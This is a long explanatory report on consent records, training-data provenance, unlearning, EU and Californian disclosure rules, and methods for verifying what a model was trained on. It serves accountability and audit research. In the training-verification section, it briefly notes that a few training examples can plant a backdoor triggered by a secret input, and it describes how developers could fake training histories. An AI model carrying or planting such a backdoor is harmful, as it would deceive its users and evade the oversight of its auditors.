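If the patient signs the record with a key held in a digital wallet on a phone, the hospital cannot later change the permitted use from "drafts replies to patients" to "any AI product" unnoticed. Many clinics would more likely have the patient tick a box on a tablet. The hospital would then sign the record with its own key, which proves only that the hospital said the patient agreed.

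Neither signature shows that the patient understood the notice. The patient may have been in pain and reading in a second language, with a nurse waiting, when they ticked the box. Pandit and colleagues accept that a record does not by itself establish that consent was valid, and treat it as the starting point for assessing validity.

It is just as hard to tell whether a person was free to refuse. Under the GDPR's recitals, controllers should not rely on consent where there is a clear imbalance of power, particularly if the controller is a public authority. A public hospital treating a sick person fits that description closely. The hospital could strengthen its case that consent was freely given by promising the same care to patients who refuse. An auditor could then compare waiting times for patients who consented and those who refused, which would be better evidence than another signed form.

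The letters also describe people who have not signed anything. A letter might mention that the patient's sister has the same inherited heart condition. The record identifies only the patient, and the patient's valid signature does not show what the sister wants.

### India's consent managers

India is trying to build consent records into national infrastructure. Its Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 creates *consent managers*, companies that let people give, review and withdraw consent to many organisations in one place. The idea extends an existing system for sharing financial data, as AZB & Partners explain in *Consent Managers under India’s DPDP Act and DPDP Rules* (2026).

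An Indian consent manager might let a patient see a hospital's training request and a bank's request in the same app, approve one and refuse the other, and change either answer later. Rijo (2026), in *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor*, contrasts these managers, which owe their duties to the individual, with the suppliers of consent pop-ups on European websites, which work for the website. India's 2025 rules also require consent managers to keep consent records for at least seven years and to pass on personal data in a form they cannot read.

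Registration for consent managers opened on 13 November 2026 to Indian companies with a net worth of at least 20 million rupees. The Data Protection Board is supposed to assess the applications, but it had no chairperson or members as of 14 November, according to Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026). The government had invited applications for those posts in May. People cannot act through a consent manager until 13 May 2027, when the main duties on companies also begin. Constitutional challenges are pending before the Supreme Court, according to King Stubb & Kasiva, an Indian law firm.

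Even a fully working system would not cover much AI training, because the Act doesn't apply to personal data that people have made public themselves. A consent manager can tell the hospital that someone has withdrawn consent, but it cannot see whether the hospital deletes any data.

### Who can consent for a group?

Some data describe a community as much as any one member. In 1990 researchers at Arizona State University began collecting blood from members of the Havasupai Tribe to study diabetes. The donors signed a consent form that referred more broadly to behavioural and medical disorders, and researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia and the tribe's ancestral migrations. Many members objected strongly, partly because the migration research contradicted the tribe's own account of its origins. In 2010 the university paid $700,000 to 41 members and returned the samples. Better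 individual consent forms might have prevented part of this dispute, but a donor who agreed to migration research would still have exposed the whole tribe to its findings.

Indigenous data sovereignty is the principle that Indigenous peoples have the right to control data about their citizens, lands and cultures. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance set out the CARE principles in 2019: collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The principles are a response to an open-data movement that promotes making data easy to find and reuse but focuses less on who benefits.

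Local Contexts, an organisation that supports Indigenous communities, offers labels that put some of this into practice. A community can label a recording of a song to tell users that the song is meant for a certain season or that the community doesn't want it used commercially. A museum that holds the recording but has no authority to label it can attach a notice saying that Indigenous rights may apply. The labels are not licences and have no legal force of their own. A crawler that copies the recording without its catalogue page would lose the label, much as the copied photograph lost its gallery's robots.txt.

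On 14 November 2025, the engineering association IEEE (2025) published IEEE 2890, a recommended practice on the provenance of Indigenous Peoples' data. The standard, which remains active, sets common parameters for recording how data relate to Indigenous peoples, including for later uses that nobody planned when the data were collected. Native Nations Institute's *The World's First Indigenous Data Standard* lists AI and machine learning among the fields IEEE 2890 is meant for. Because it is a recommended practice, developers need not follow it unless a law, funder or contract requires them to.

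A developer can learn from a provenance record which people to ask, but not who may consent on their behalf. An elected tribal government may have legal authority, while custom gives a particular family responsibility for a song. Members who live elsewhere may disagree with both the government and the family. The safest course is to ask for the community's agreement as well as each contributor's, and to record who answered for the community and under what rule. Some groups, however, have no government that could answer for them. If twelve of the hospital's patients share a rare inherited disease, a patients' association could advise them but would have no mandate to consent on their behalf.

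### Tracing what people contributed

Communities often give opinions, ratings and complaints as well as data, then never learn whether anyone used them. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes a Participation Ledger that would link each contribution to later changes in an AI system.

Suppose residents at a planning workshop notice that an image generator keeps drawing parks without continuous wheelchair-accessible paths. The ledger records their complaint, its consent terms and any payment due. The residents may, for example, allow developers to use their prompts for testing but not for training. When engineers change the system, they link the change to the complaint and to a test that anyone can repeat. If a later version fails the test, an authorised community representative can issue a "capability voucher" to request that the feature be paused.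 Contributors can also earn credits when their test reveals a fault.

Mushkani looked for the necessary information in public documents from four urban AI projects. All four described the scope of consent only partially, one reported its payment terms, and none fully linked contributions to specific changes. The projects may have kept better records privately. The ledger has had no long-term trial in a working public service. Its links record the changes that engineers say they made in response to a contribution, but the contribution may not have been the real cause. A voucher binds only organisations that have agreed to obey it.

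### Following a withdrawal

Patient P-4471 withdraws consent on 4 May, seven weeks after the hospital finished fine-tuning. Under the GDPR, the withdrawal doesn't make the earlier training unlawful. The hospital must stop any use that depends on the consent and erase the data unless it has another legal ground for keeping them.

The hospital will probably keep the original letters, because hospitals have a legal duty to keep medical records. It must delete the training copy. It must also delete the copies at the cloud company and on an engineer's laptop, which it can find only if somebody recorded them. Backups usually take longer to delete, and the hospital needs a list of deletions to repeat if it ever restores a backup.

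Removing the patient's data from derived datasets is harder. Engineers may have turned the letters into question-and-answer pairs or used them to generate artificial letters. If each item is labelled with the number of its source letter, the hospital can delete the items that came from this patient. If the engineers removed the numbers to protect privacy, they may no longer know which items those are, although a rare diagnosis could still identify the patient.

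Training doesn't store the letters in the model as files that someone could delete, but models sometimes memorise passages and repeat them. In its 2024 opinion, the EDPB said that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting those data, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant. If the assistant can still produce the patient's diagnosis, a request for erasure may apply to the model's weights. CNIL accepts that cost or practical difficulty can sometimes justify refusing such a request.

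The rules are tougher if the consent was never valid. According to the EDPB, regulators may then order a developer to delete the whole dataset or the model. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission similarly made the photo app company Everalbum delete facial recognition models it built from users' pictures.

By now the hospital may have trained a smaller model on the assistant's answers, or given the assistant's weights to a clinic that fine-tuned them again. Any such model may retain something from the letters, and the hospital cannot recall a copy it doesn't control.

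### Retraining and unlearning

The cleanest remedy is to retrain. The engineers remove the patient's letters, go back to the licensed model as it was before fine-tuning, and fine-tune it again on the remaining letters. For a few thousand letters, this might take hours. Retraining the supplier's general model could take months and cost many millions of dollars, so a withdrawal is much easier to honour at the hospital than at the supplier. The hospital could also collect withdrawals and retrain every three months, provided that it tells patients about the delay.

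Machine unlearning methods try to get the same result as retraining the whole model, but with less computation. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposed dividing the training data into parts, training a model on each, and combining the models' answers. With 20 parts, one patient's withdrawal means retraining one model out of 20. The saving shrinks quickly as more patients withdraw. If 20 withdraw at once, and each one's letters are in a randomly chosen part, about 13 of the 20 models will need retraining on average. Running 20 language models for every reply would also be expensive.

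Most methods for language models instead adjust the finished weights. A common one reverses the usual training step to make the unwanted text less likely, while continuing to train on other text so that the model keeps its abilities. This is cheap, but tests have found serious weaknesses:

- Shi and colleagues (2024) tested eight methods in *MUSE*. Most reduced word-for-word repetition, but only one avoided leaving strong signs of which texts the developer had tried to remove.
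- Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, studied methods designed to preserve a model's usefulness. The models retained 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge on average, and 83% after the researchers compressed the weights in a routine way.
- Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, trained models on some of the facts they had supposedly forgotten, then asked about other facts from the same set. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy.

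These results suggest that such methods often hide information instead of removing it. Hiding it may be enough to stop the assistant from mentioning the patient by accident, but a filter that blocks the patient's name may do the same. The hospital would still have a poor basis for telling the patient that the letters are gone, especially if it plans to share the weights. Even if the hospital retrains the model without the letters, proving this to an outsider is a separate problem.

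### Permanent records and the right to erasure

An auditor wants records that nobody can alter or remove, while a patient who withdraws may want every trace deleted. The hospital may need to keep some records to show that it had consent in March and acted on the withdrawal in May. The GDPR exempts data needed for legal claims from erasure, but this doesn't justify publishing a patient's history in a permanent log.

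The usual solution is to log only commitments. The hospital keeps the consent record in an ordinary database, combines it with a long random number so that nobody can guess its contents from the hash, and publishes only the resulting hash in the log. To erase the record, the hospital deletes both the record and the random number. After that, nobody can learn anything about the record from the hash left in the log.

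For the training list, too, the hospital should make a separate commitment for each letter and publish a hash of the list of commitments. If the hospital later deletes one patient's letters, an auditor can still check the list and open every entry except the deleted ones. If the hospital had instead published a single hash of all the letters on 1 March, the auditor could not recompute it after the deletion.

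Those entries will remain closed, so a dishonest hospital could delete embarrassing records and claim that the patients had withdrawn consent. A signed withdrawal request for each deletion would help, but the hospital would then have to keep another personal record. If the patient's receipt includes the random number, the patient can still show what the hospital logged on 12 January, even after the hospital has erased its own copy.

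Commitments don't remove every privacy risk, because the log still shows when each entry appeared. A colleague who knows that only one patient visited the front desk that evening could guess whose withdrawal it was. Mushkani's ledger would also store hashes instead of content where possible. Mushkani acknowledges that auditability can conflict with the right to withdraw, and leaves each organisation to set rules for redaction and access.

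## What do provenance records of training data contain, and how good are they?

The company that supplied the general model would need a source label for each of billions of web pages to trace its training data the way the hospital can trace numbered letters. Developers usually lose much of that information while preparing the data.

### One article's path into a model

Suppose a nurse writes an article about living with a pacemaker for a heart charity's website. A line at the foot of the page lets others reuse the article for non-commercial purposes if they credit the nurse. The article quotes a patient, who agreed to appear on the charity's site by signing a form that is kept in a filing cabinet.

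1. Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages, fetches the article and stores it with its web address and the time of the visit. The licence survives as a line of text in the footer. The consent form was never online.
2. A team building a dataset extracts the main text and throws away menus and footers, including the licence. It also removes duplicates. If a health portal had copied the article, the team might keep the portal's version and delete the charity's, leaving the wrong address on record.
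3. The team publishes the filtered collection under a licence of its own. FineWeb, a large web dataset from the company Hugging Face, keeps each page's address and crawl date and has a licence that allows commercial use. That licence covers the work of compiling the dataset and cannot waive the nurse's copyright, but a hurried developer could easily misread it.
4. An AI company combines the collection with computer code, books and licensed news in chosen proportions, called a *mixture*. Its software converts the text to numbers and usually drops the addresses, because training doesn't need them.
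5. Another company has a model turn the article into ten question-and-answer pairs and publishes them in a fine-tuning set labelled "synthetic, free for commercial use". The hospital's engineers download the set and mix it with the patient letters.

The hospital is now training on the nurse's article and has a document saying that it's allowed to. Storage costs don't explain the loss, because a 200-byte record of each document's address, date and hash would add only 2 terabytes to the 30 terabytes needed for 10 billion documents averaging 3 kilobytes each. Finding the licence is harder, because websites state their terms in many different ways and consent forms are rarely online.

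### Describing the path with PROV

W3C published PROV, a general model for provenance records, in 2013. An *entity* is a thing such as a file or a web page. An *activity* is something that happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An *agent* is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for what happened. In simplified notation, the second step above becomes:

```
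entity(crawled-page)
entity(clean-text)
activity(filtering)
agent(dataset-team)

used(filtering, crawled-page)
wasGeneratedBy(clean-text, filtering)
wasDerivedFrom(clean-text, crawled-page)
wasAssociatedWith(filtering, dataset-team)
```

If every step had a record like this, the hospital could trace a question about pacemakers back to the charity's page. Another relation, `actedOnBehalfOf`, could show that the dataset team was a contractor working for the AI company.

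PROV has no built-in terms for licences or consent, so the team would have to add them as attributes. The team could also leave out the health portal, accidentally or deliberately, and still produce a valid PROV file.

### Datasheets, metadata and bills of materials

Few AI developers publish a history of each document, and the common formats describe whole datasets instead. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru et al., 2018) proposed the best-known format, the datasheet, which is a questionnaire that a dataset's creators answer in prose. It asks why they made the dataset, how they collected and cleaned the data, who will maintain it, and whether the people described in the data consented and could later withdraw. Gebru and colleagues did not want software to fill it in, because they hoped the questions would make creators think about their choices.

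Records written in prose are hard to search when a company uses thousands of datasets, so the Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, published standard fields for datasets that pass from one organisation to another. The fields include the source, licence, place of origin and location of any consent documents. In 2025 the standards body OASIS set up a committee to develop an open standard based on these fields. Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Blueprints of Trust* that work on machine-readable formats was still unfinished, although engineers, lawyers and purchasing departments already wanted to use them.

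An AI *bill of materials* extends a practice from software security, in which companies list the components of each product so that when someone discovers a flaw in a component, they can quickly find which products contain it. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now cover models and datasets as well as software.

| Format | What it describes | Licence | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | One dataset, in prose | Asks about terms of use and third-party restrictions | Asks whether and how people consented, and how they could withdraw |
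| Data & Trust Alliance standards | One dataset, in standard fields | Has a field for it | Has a field for where the documents are |
| SPDX 3.0 | Software, models and datasets, with links such as "trained on" | Recorded for each component | No dedicated field, though it can flag sensitive personal information |
| CycloneDX | Software, models and datasets, with an embedded model card | Recorded for each component | No dedicated field, though it can name a dataset's owners and custodians |

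If the nurse complained about the question-and-answer set, a hospital with bills of materials could find every model it had trained on that set. But the hospital could not have discovered the problem from those records, because the set's entry would repeat the publisher's mistaken licence.

Sidhpurwala and colleagues recommend recording hashes or signatures at several stages of the data's handling. These would reveal any change to the dataset after publication, but not a licence that was already wrong by then. People also write most provenance documents by hand, often after the work is finished. AIBoMGen, a research prototype, has the training platform generate and sign the bill of materials instead.

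### What a signed model proves

A publisher can also sign the finished model. Software released as version 1.0 in 2025 by the Open Source Security Foundation hashes each of the model's files and signs the list of hashes, so verification fails if any weight has changed.

In a 2023 demonstration, the company Mithril Security edited an open model from the research group EleutherAI to give a false answer about the first person on the Moon, then uploaded it under the name "EleuterAI". A user who required EleutherAI's own signature would have rejected the file, but one who accepted any valid signature could still have been fooled, because the impostor could sign too.

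A valid signature on a model file shows that the file is the one its publisher released, but not how the publisher trained the model. A model trained entirely on stolen books would still pass the signature check.

### What audits found

In an audit released in October 2023, the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of machine learning researchers and lawyers, checked the licence records of more than 1,800 text datasets, mostly used for fine-tuning. Annotators traced each dataset from its hosting page back to its original creators and compared the licences. Popular hosting sites gave no licence for more than 70% of the datasets, and the error rate for licences exceeded 50%. Tracing the sources reduced the share without a known licence to about 30%. The correct licences were often stricter than the ones on the hosting sites.

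These figures describe the sites in 2023, and some labels have improved since, partly because the group published its corrections. Later work suggests the underlying problem is still common. In December 2024 the initiative published an audit of nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets. Fewer than a third of the datasets had restrictive licences, but more than 80% of the content they drew on had non-commercial restrictions, as the nurse's article does.

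Restrictions also disappear later in the chain. Jewitt and colleagues compared licences across Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub in 2025 and found that, in 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application, developers removed restrictive terms by putting the application under a more permissive licence.

### The EU's public summary

Companies wrote all of these records voluntarily. Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act makes one kind compulsory. Anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train it. Open-source developers have to comply too. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what to include:

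- **Size and type.** Developers tick one of three ranges. For text, the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion *tokens* (words or pieces of words), so two developers could tick the same box although one had used 10,000 times as much text as the other.
- **Public datasets.** Developers name any dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data they used for that type of content, and describe the rest in general terms.
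- **Private datasets.** For data licensed from rights holders, developers state only that they have such licences and whether the data are text, images or something else. They name other private datasets only if these are already publicly known.
- **Scraped websites.** Developers name their crawlers, describe how these behave and list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken. Small companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.
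- **User data and synthetic data.** Developers state whether they trained on people's use of their products, and identify other AI models whose output they used.
- **Processing.** Developers describe how they respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content.

The nurse would probably learn very little from such a summary. The list of scraped domains covers only pages the developer collected itself or had someone collect for it. If the article arrived through Common Crawl, the developer has to name Common Crawl but not the charity's website. Even if the developer's own crawler fetched the article, the charity's website would be listed only if it was among the top 10%. The Commission recommends that developers answer rights holders who ask about unlisted domains, but doesn't require it.

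The hospital's letters would not appear in any summary either. Under Commission guidelines, an organisation that modifies someone else's model normally takes on these duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and fine-tuning on a few thousand letters uses far less.

These gaps are largely deliberate. The Commission wanted to protect trade secrets, so developers don't have to disclose the proportions of their data mixture or exactly how they select data. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises this compromise. The group had proposed its own template, in which developers would give precise figures for the size and composition of their datasets.

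### Enforcement since August 2026

The duty took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand corrections, and fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It checks whether a company has filled in the template correctly, but will not investigate whether a particular work was in the training data.

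The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers, describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, including developers that had not published a summary or had ignored informal questions. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for failing to reply.

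### How researchers grade the summaries

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) presents a method for comparing the summaries. The method divides the template into 242 small checks, with separate checks, for example, for the developer's name and contact details. An evaluator scores each check 0, 0.5 or 1 and multiplies the score by a weight for the question's importance, so a partly sufficient answer to a question with a weight of 3 earns 1.5 points.

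The scores produce two grades: *transparency*, which depends on whether the answers are clear, complete, consistent and correct, and *usefulness*, which depends on whether people can find and understand them. Optional fields count as if they were compulsory, so developers score higher if they disclose more than the law requires. The average excludes sections that don't apply.

In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues found only four summaries, plus a Microsoft document that resembled one. The summary for Apertus, the open Swiss model, scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness, while Microsoft's document scored 33% and 25%. They found no such document from any of the six best-known developers they searched first, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

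The threat of enforcement seems to have helped. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* now lists 80 summaries, 64 of which the lab has graded. It also lists 46 models that the lab thinks need a summary but for which it found none. The count of 46 is preliminary. For example, OpenAI has published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, which might not need its own if it is based on Luna.

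| Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Pleias (two summaries) | A to A+ | A+ |
| Apertus (two summaries) | B+ to A | A+ |
| Google (two summaries) | C+ | C |
| OpenAI (all graded summaries) | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic (all graded summaries) | C to C+ | D+ |
| Meta (all graded summaries) | C | D+ |
| Microsoft's Phi-4 | D | F |

The low grades often reflect missing facts that a developer could easily supply. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported on 7 August that most developers named Common Crawl without stating which version they used. Common Crawl publishes new versions regularly, so a website owner could not tell whether a page was included. No developer had listed the websites it crawled. Some wording was vague, such as Microsoft's statement that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content.

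A summary can get a high grade and still be false, because the evaluators read it but have no access to the training data. A developer that copied a pirate library could get an A by leaving the library out of the summary and filling in every other field neatly. Outsiders have more reason to trust the Apertus summary because they can compare it with the team's published code.

The grades also partly reflect how much a developer has to explain. Bria AI, which makes image generators, says it trains only on licensed data. Few of the template's questions apply to such a company. Its first summary got an A for usefulness, though the evaluators did not see the licences.

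Courts can look further than either the graders or the public because they can order a company to search again and produce internal records. In a copyright case, Meta identified only nine magazine issues, spread over 17 years, that it had used to train its AI. The judge said that the likelihood of Meta having used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. The judge's doubt doesn't prove that the list was incomplete.

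### Why developers write so little

Developers argue that their choice of data is a valuable secret. Elon Musk's xAI told a federal court that finding good training data takes a lot of time and money and that forced disclosure would "eviscerate" trade secret protection, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026).

This is a reasonable argument for keeping mixtures and filtering methods private, which the EU template already allows. It is much weaker for details such as which version of Common Crawl a developer used, because any competitor can download every version.

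Lawsuits give developers another reason to be brief. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that copyright cases have rewarded opacity. A company that names a disputed collection in a public document gives evidence to the people suing it. The AI Accountability Lab found in August that none of the data sources at issue in current lawsuits appeared in the summaries.

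The work of filling in the template is a less convincing explanation, since small organisations such as Pleias have done it better than far richer companies. The small organisations may also have less to hide, because several set out to use only open data.

Orr doubts that longer lists of sources would be enough. They wouldn't explain why a crawler visited some sites before others, and those choices can favour older, well-connected English-language institutions. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares disclosure rules to nutrition labels on food and argues that policymakers have paid too little attention to research on which disclosures work.

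### California's law and the case against it

Since 1 January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish "a high-level summary" of their training data. The bill's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), lists 12 topics for the summary but provides no form to fill in.

| | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish | Providers of general-purpose models | Developers of generative AI for the public, including those who substantially modify an existing system |
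| Sources | Large public datasets and the most heavily scraped domains | The sources or owners of the datasets |
| Copyright | How the developer respected opt-outs | Whether the data include protected material |
| Personal data | Whether the developer trained on user data, and from which services | Whether the datasets include personal information |
| Older models | Summary due by 2 August 2027 | Already due for anything released since 1 January 2022 |
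| Penalty | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | None in the law itself |

California's law can apply to fine-tuning that is too small to trigger the EU duty. A Californian hospital that fine-tuned an assistant for patients would probably have to give a general description of the letters it trained on. The law would not apply if only the hospital's medical staff used the assistant, because it does not count them as members of the public. A developer that published nothing would most likely face a case under the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

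In January 2026 xAI asked a federal court to stop California from enforcing the law while its lawsuit continued. The company argues that the law is too vague, forces it to speak in violation of the First Amendment and takes its trade secrets without compensation. California replies that the law requires only factual, high-level descriptions that help people compare products, and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal.

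The court refused xAI's request in early March. The judge objected to the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals about the AI model development industry", quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). On appeal, the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University supported the state in a brief, described in its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). The brief argues that courts should review laws requiring accurate information about commercial products less strictly than other limits on speech.

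The appeal court heard the case on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. Popular AI reports that the court had published no decision by 28 November. The court is considering only whether to suspend enforcement against xAI, so the constitutional questions will remain open whichever side wins. The law remains in force for now. OpenAI has complied by issuing a statement that groups the data for all its systems into broad sources, such as public material and information from users. The nurse could learn from it that OpenAI trains on public web pages, but not whether the pacemaker article was one of them.

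## Can it be proved what a model was, or was not, trained on?

Outsiders can compare the Apertus summary with the team's published code, but they still have to assume that the team ran that code on that data. A developer can remove this assumption by letting a verifier check the training itself. If the developer refuses, outsiders can only test the finished model for traces of particular texts.

### The claim as an equation

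Training consists of many small steps. In each one, the software takes a *batch* of examples, calculates how to change the weights so that the model predicts those examples slightly better, and makes the change. The software also makes random choices, such as the order of the examples, which all follow from a starting number called a *seed*. A claim about training then has this form:

```
W = T(D, r)
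```

W stands for the finished weights, D for the data and r for the random choices. T is the training procedure, which includes the code, the settings and, in fine-tuning, the licensed model the hospital starts from. The developer commits to T, D and r before training and to W afterwards. The verifier has to establish that running T on the committed D and r produces the committed W.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) calls a method for proving what a model was trained on a *proof of training data*. The method should almost always pass an honest developer and fail one who names a different dataset, even if that developer spends more computing power on the deception than on the training. The obvious method is to repeat the whole training, but a government that did this for every model would need as much computing power as all the developers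 put together. Practical methods therefore check only part of the training.

### Checking a sample of steps

*Proof of learning*, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses *checkpoints*, the copies of the weights that developers save during training. Suppose the hospital pays a cloud company to fine-tune its assistant in 200 steps. To check step 120, an auditor loads the checkpoint from the end of step 119, reruns step 120 on the letters the company says it used, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. In longer runs, developers save checkpoints less often, so the auditor reruns the many steps between one checkpoint and the next.

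The company must commit to all its checkpoints and batches before the auditor chooses what to check. Otherwise it could fake only the steps it knew the auditor would not check.

If k of the n steps are false and the auditor checks m of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is:

```
P = 1 - C(n-k, m) / C(n, m)
```

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and the fraction is the chance that every step the auditor picks is honest. With 10 false steps out of 200, the first pick is honest with probability 190/200, the second with probability 189/199, and so on down to 181/191 for the tenth. Multiplying these gives 59.15%, so an auditor who checks ten steps catches the company 40.85% of the time. The figures below for ten checks come from *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026).

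| False steps out of 200 | Chance of catching one with 10 checks | Checks needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00% | 180 |
| 5 | 22.83% | 74 |
| 10 | 40.85% | 41 |

If a company skipped half the training steps to save money, checking a sample of ten would expose it more than 99.9% of the time. Sampling is unlikely to catch a single false step, though one may be enough to do harm. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, point out that a few training examples can plant a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when someone uses a secret trigger.

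An auditor can try to improve the odds by checking the most unusual steps first. Xia and colleagues rank steps by how much the weights moved and how sharply the *loss* changed. Loss measures how badly a model predicts a text. In tests on a model with 7 billion weights, they altered 5 steps out of 200. When the altered steps changed the weights four times too fast, 19 checks gave the auditor a 90% chance of catching at least one, the same chance as 74 random checks. When the altered steps skipped the update altogether, the auditor needed 92 checks in two of the three runs, which is worse than choosing at random. The researchers calculated these numbers knowing where the altered steps were, but a real auditor wouldn't know that or which kind of cheating to expect.

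They also ran a complete audit of a 100-step run that contained three planted falsehoods. The auditor caught one of them, a false report about step 35, after re-running 34 steps. The training took 363 seconds and the audit took 145, so checking a sample can still take a large fraction of the training time.

### False histories

A dishonest developer might invent a training history in which every step passes verification. For example, the developer could choose "random" starting weights that are already close to the finished ones, or arrange the data so that each batch pushes the weights in the direction the developer wants.

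Choi and colleagues block both tricks by calculating the seed from the hashes of all the training examples and a small number that the developer picks. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data, so changing a comma in one letter changes the starting weights and the position of every letter. This makes it infeasible to work backwards from the finished weights to a suitable dataset.

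The researchers also found a test that takes little compute and doesn't require re-running the training. Just after a model has trained on a batch, its loss on those examples is unusually low compared with similar examples it wasn't trained on, and the effect then fades. A verifier can check whether each checkpoint shows this drop on the data it was supposedly just trained on. For the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, testing 1% of the data would take about 1.3% as much compute as the original training. The test detected a false training history that the researchers had made by joining two separate runs.

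It cannot expose extra data that the developer never mentioned, because the verifier doesn't know what to test for. Re-running the right segment would reveal the extra data, but a modest amount in a few segments would probably go undetected. Choi and colleagues say their method cannot yet detect copyright violations. The nurse's pacemaker article, one page among billions, would be far too small for it to detect.

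Another drawback of re-running is that the auditor needs the hospital patients' letters. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes re-running the step on computers that both sides trust, with no outside connection and no permanent storage. The auditor would then learn whether the step matched without seeing the letters. Both sides would have to agree on the computers first, which may be easier for a hospital and its regulator than for two rival governments.

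### Why chips disagree

Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, adds the other 4 and gets 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010. AI chips split long sums among thousands of units working in parallel, and different chips split them differently.

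Tiny differences between chips' calculations can grow during training. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites experiments by Summers and Dinneen in which changing a single bit of the starting weights led to a very different final model. An honest developer could therefore fail an audit because the auditor used a different brand of chip.

Early methods accepted a near match. Choi and colleagues measure the distance between the reported checkpoint and the re-run one, divide it by how far the weights moved during the segment, and accept anything below a threshold. Someone could cheat by making small changes that each stay under the threshold but add up. Newer systems require the two checkpoints to match bit for bit.

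Donaghy and colleagues, at the company Gensyn, trained a language model with 1.61 billion weights while forcing every kind of chip to add numbers in the same order. They published the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Anyone can re-run a step on an ordinary computer and compare the results. Nobody could repeat the whole run at home, so the plan is for many volunteers to check different steps. The public can rely on the complete history only once someone has checked each step.

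*CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) avoids rounding instead of fixing the order of addition. It trains models with 4-bit numbers, which have so few digits that the chip can often add them without rounding. The software detects which sums needed no rounding and recalculates the others exactly. An 8-billion-weight model trained for 200 steps came out identical on AMD and NVIDIA chips.

| System | Where results match exactly | Added cost |
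|---|---|---|
| ReplayAudit | The same type of chip with the same software | 13–50% more running time for a 7-billion-weight model |
| OPEN-1B | NVIDIA and Apple graphics chips and ordinary processors | 5.2–6.8 times the normal running time, according to Rhyner and colleagues |
| CertiSum | AMD and NVIDIA chips | 12–77% more time per step than ordinary 4-bit training |

An auditor can also imitate the developer's chip. *Hawkeye* (2026) exactly reproduces the matrix multiplications of several NVIDIA chips on an ordinary processor, without any change to the developer's software. Leading developers may soon make their training repeatable anyway, because that makes faults easier to find. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that the training software for DeepSeek-V4, a large Chinese model, is already deterministic from end to end. An auditor could check such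 a run on the same type of hardware if DeepSeek agreed to share the checkpoints and data.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof could satisfy the auditor without exposing the letters or relying on a sample. The hospital would commit to its letters, the licensed model and the fine-tuning settings. For each training step, its software would prove that the batch came from the committed letters, that the calculation followed the committed settings, and that the new weights resulted from the old ones. The auditor would see only the commitments and the proof, not the letters, weights or intermediate results. The proof would fail if any step were false.

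Checking thousands of separate proofs would be tedious, so newer systems chain them together. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023) explains how Kaizen, a 2024 system, does this. The proof for each step also confirms that the previous step had a valid proof, so the last proof covers the whole run and is no longer than the first.

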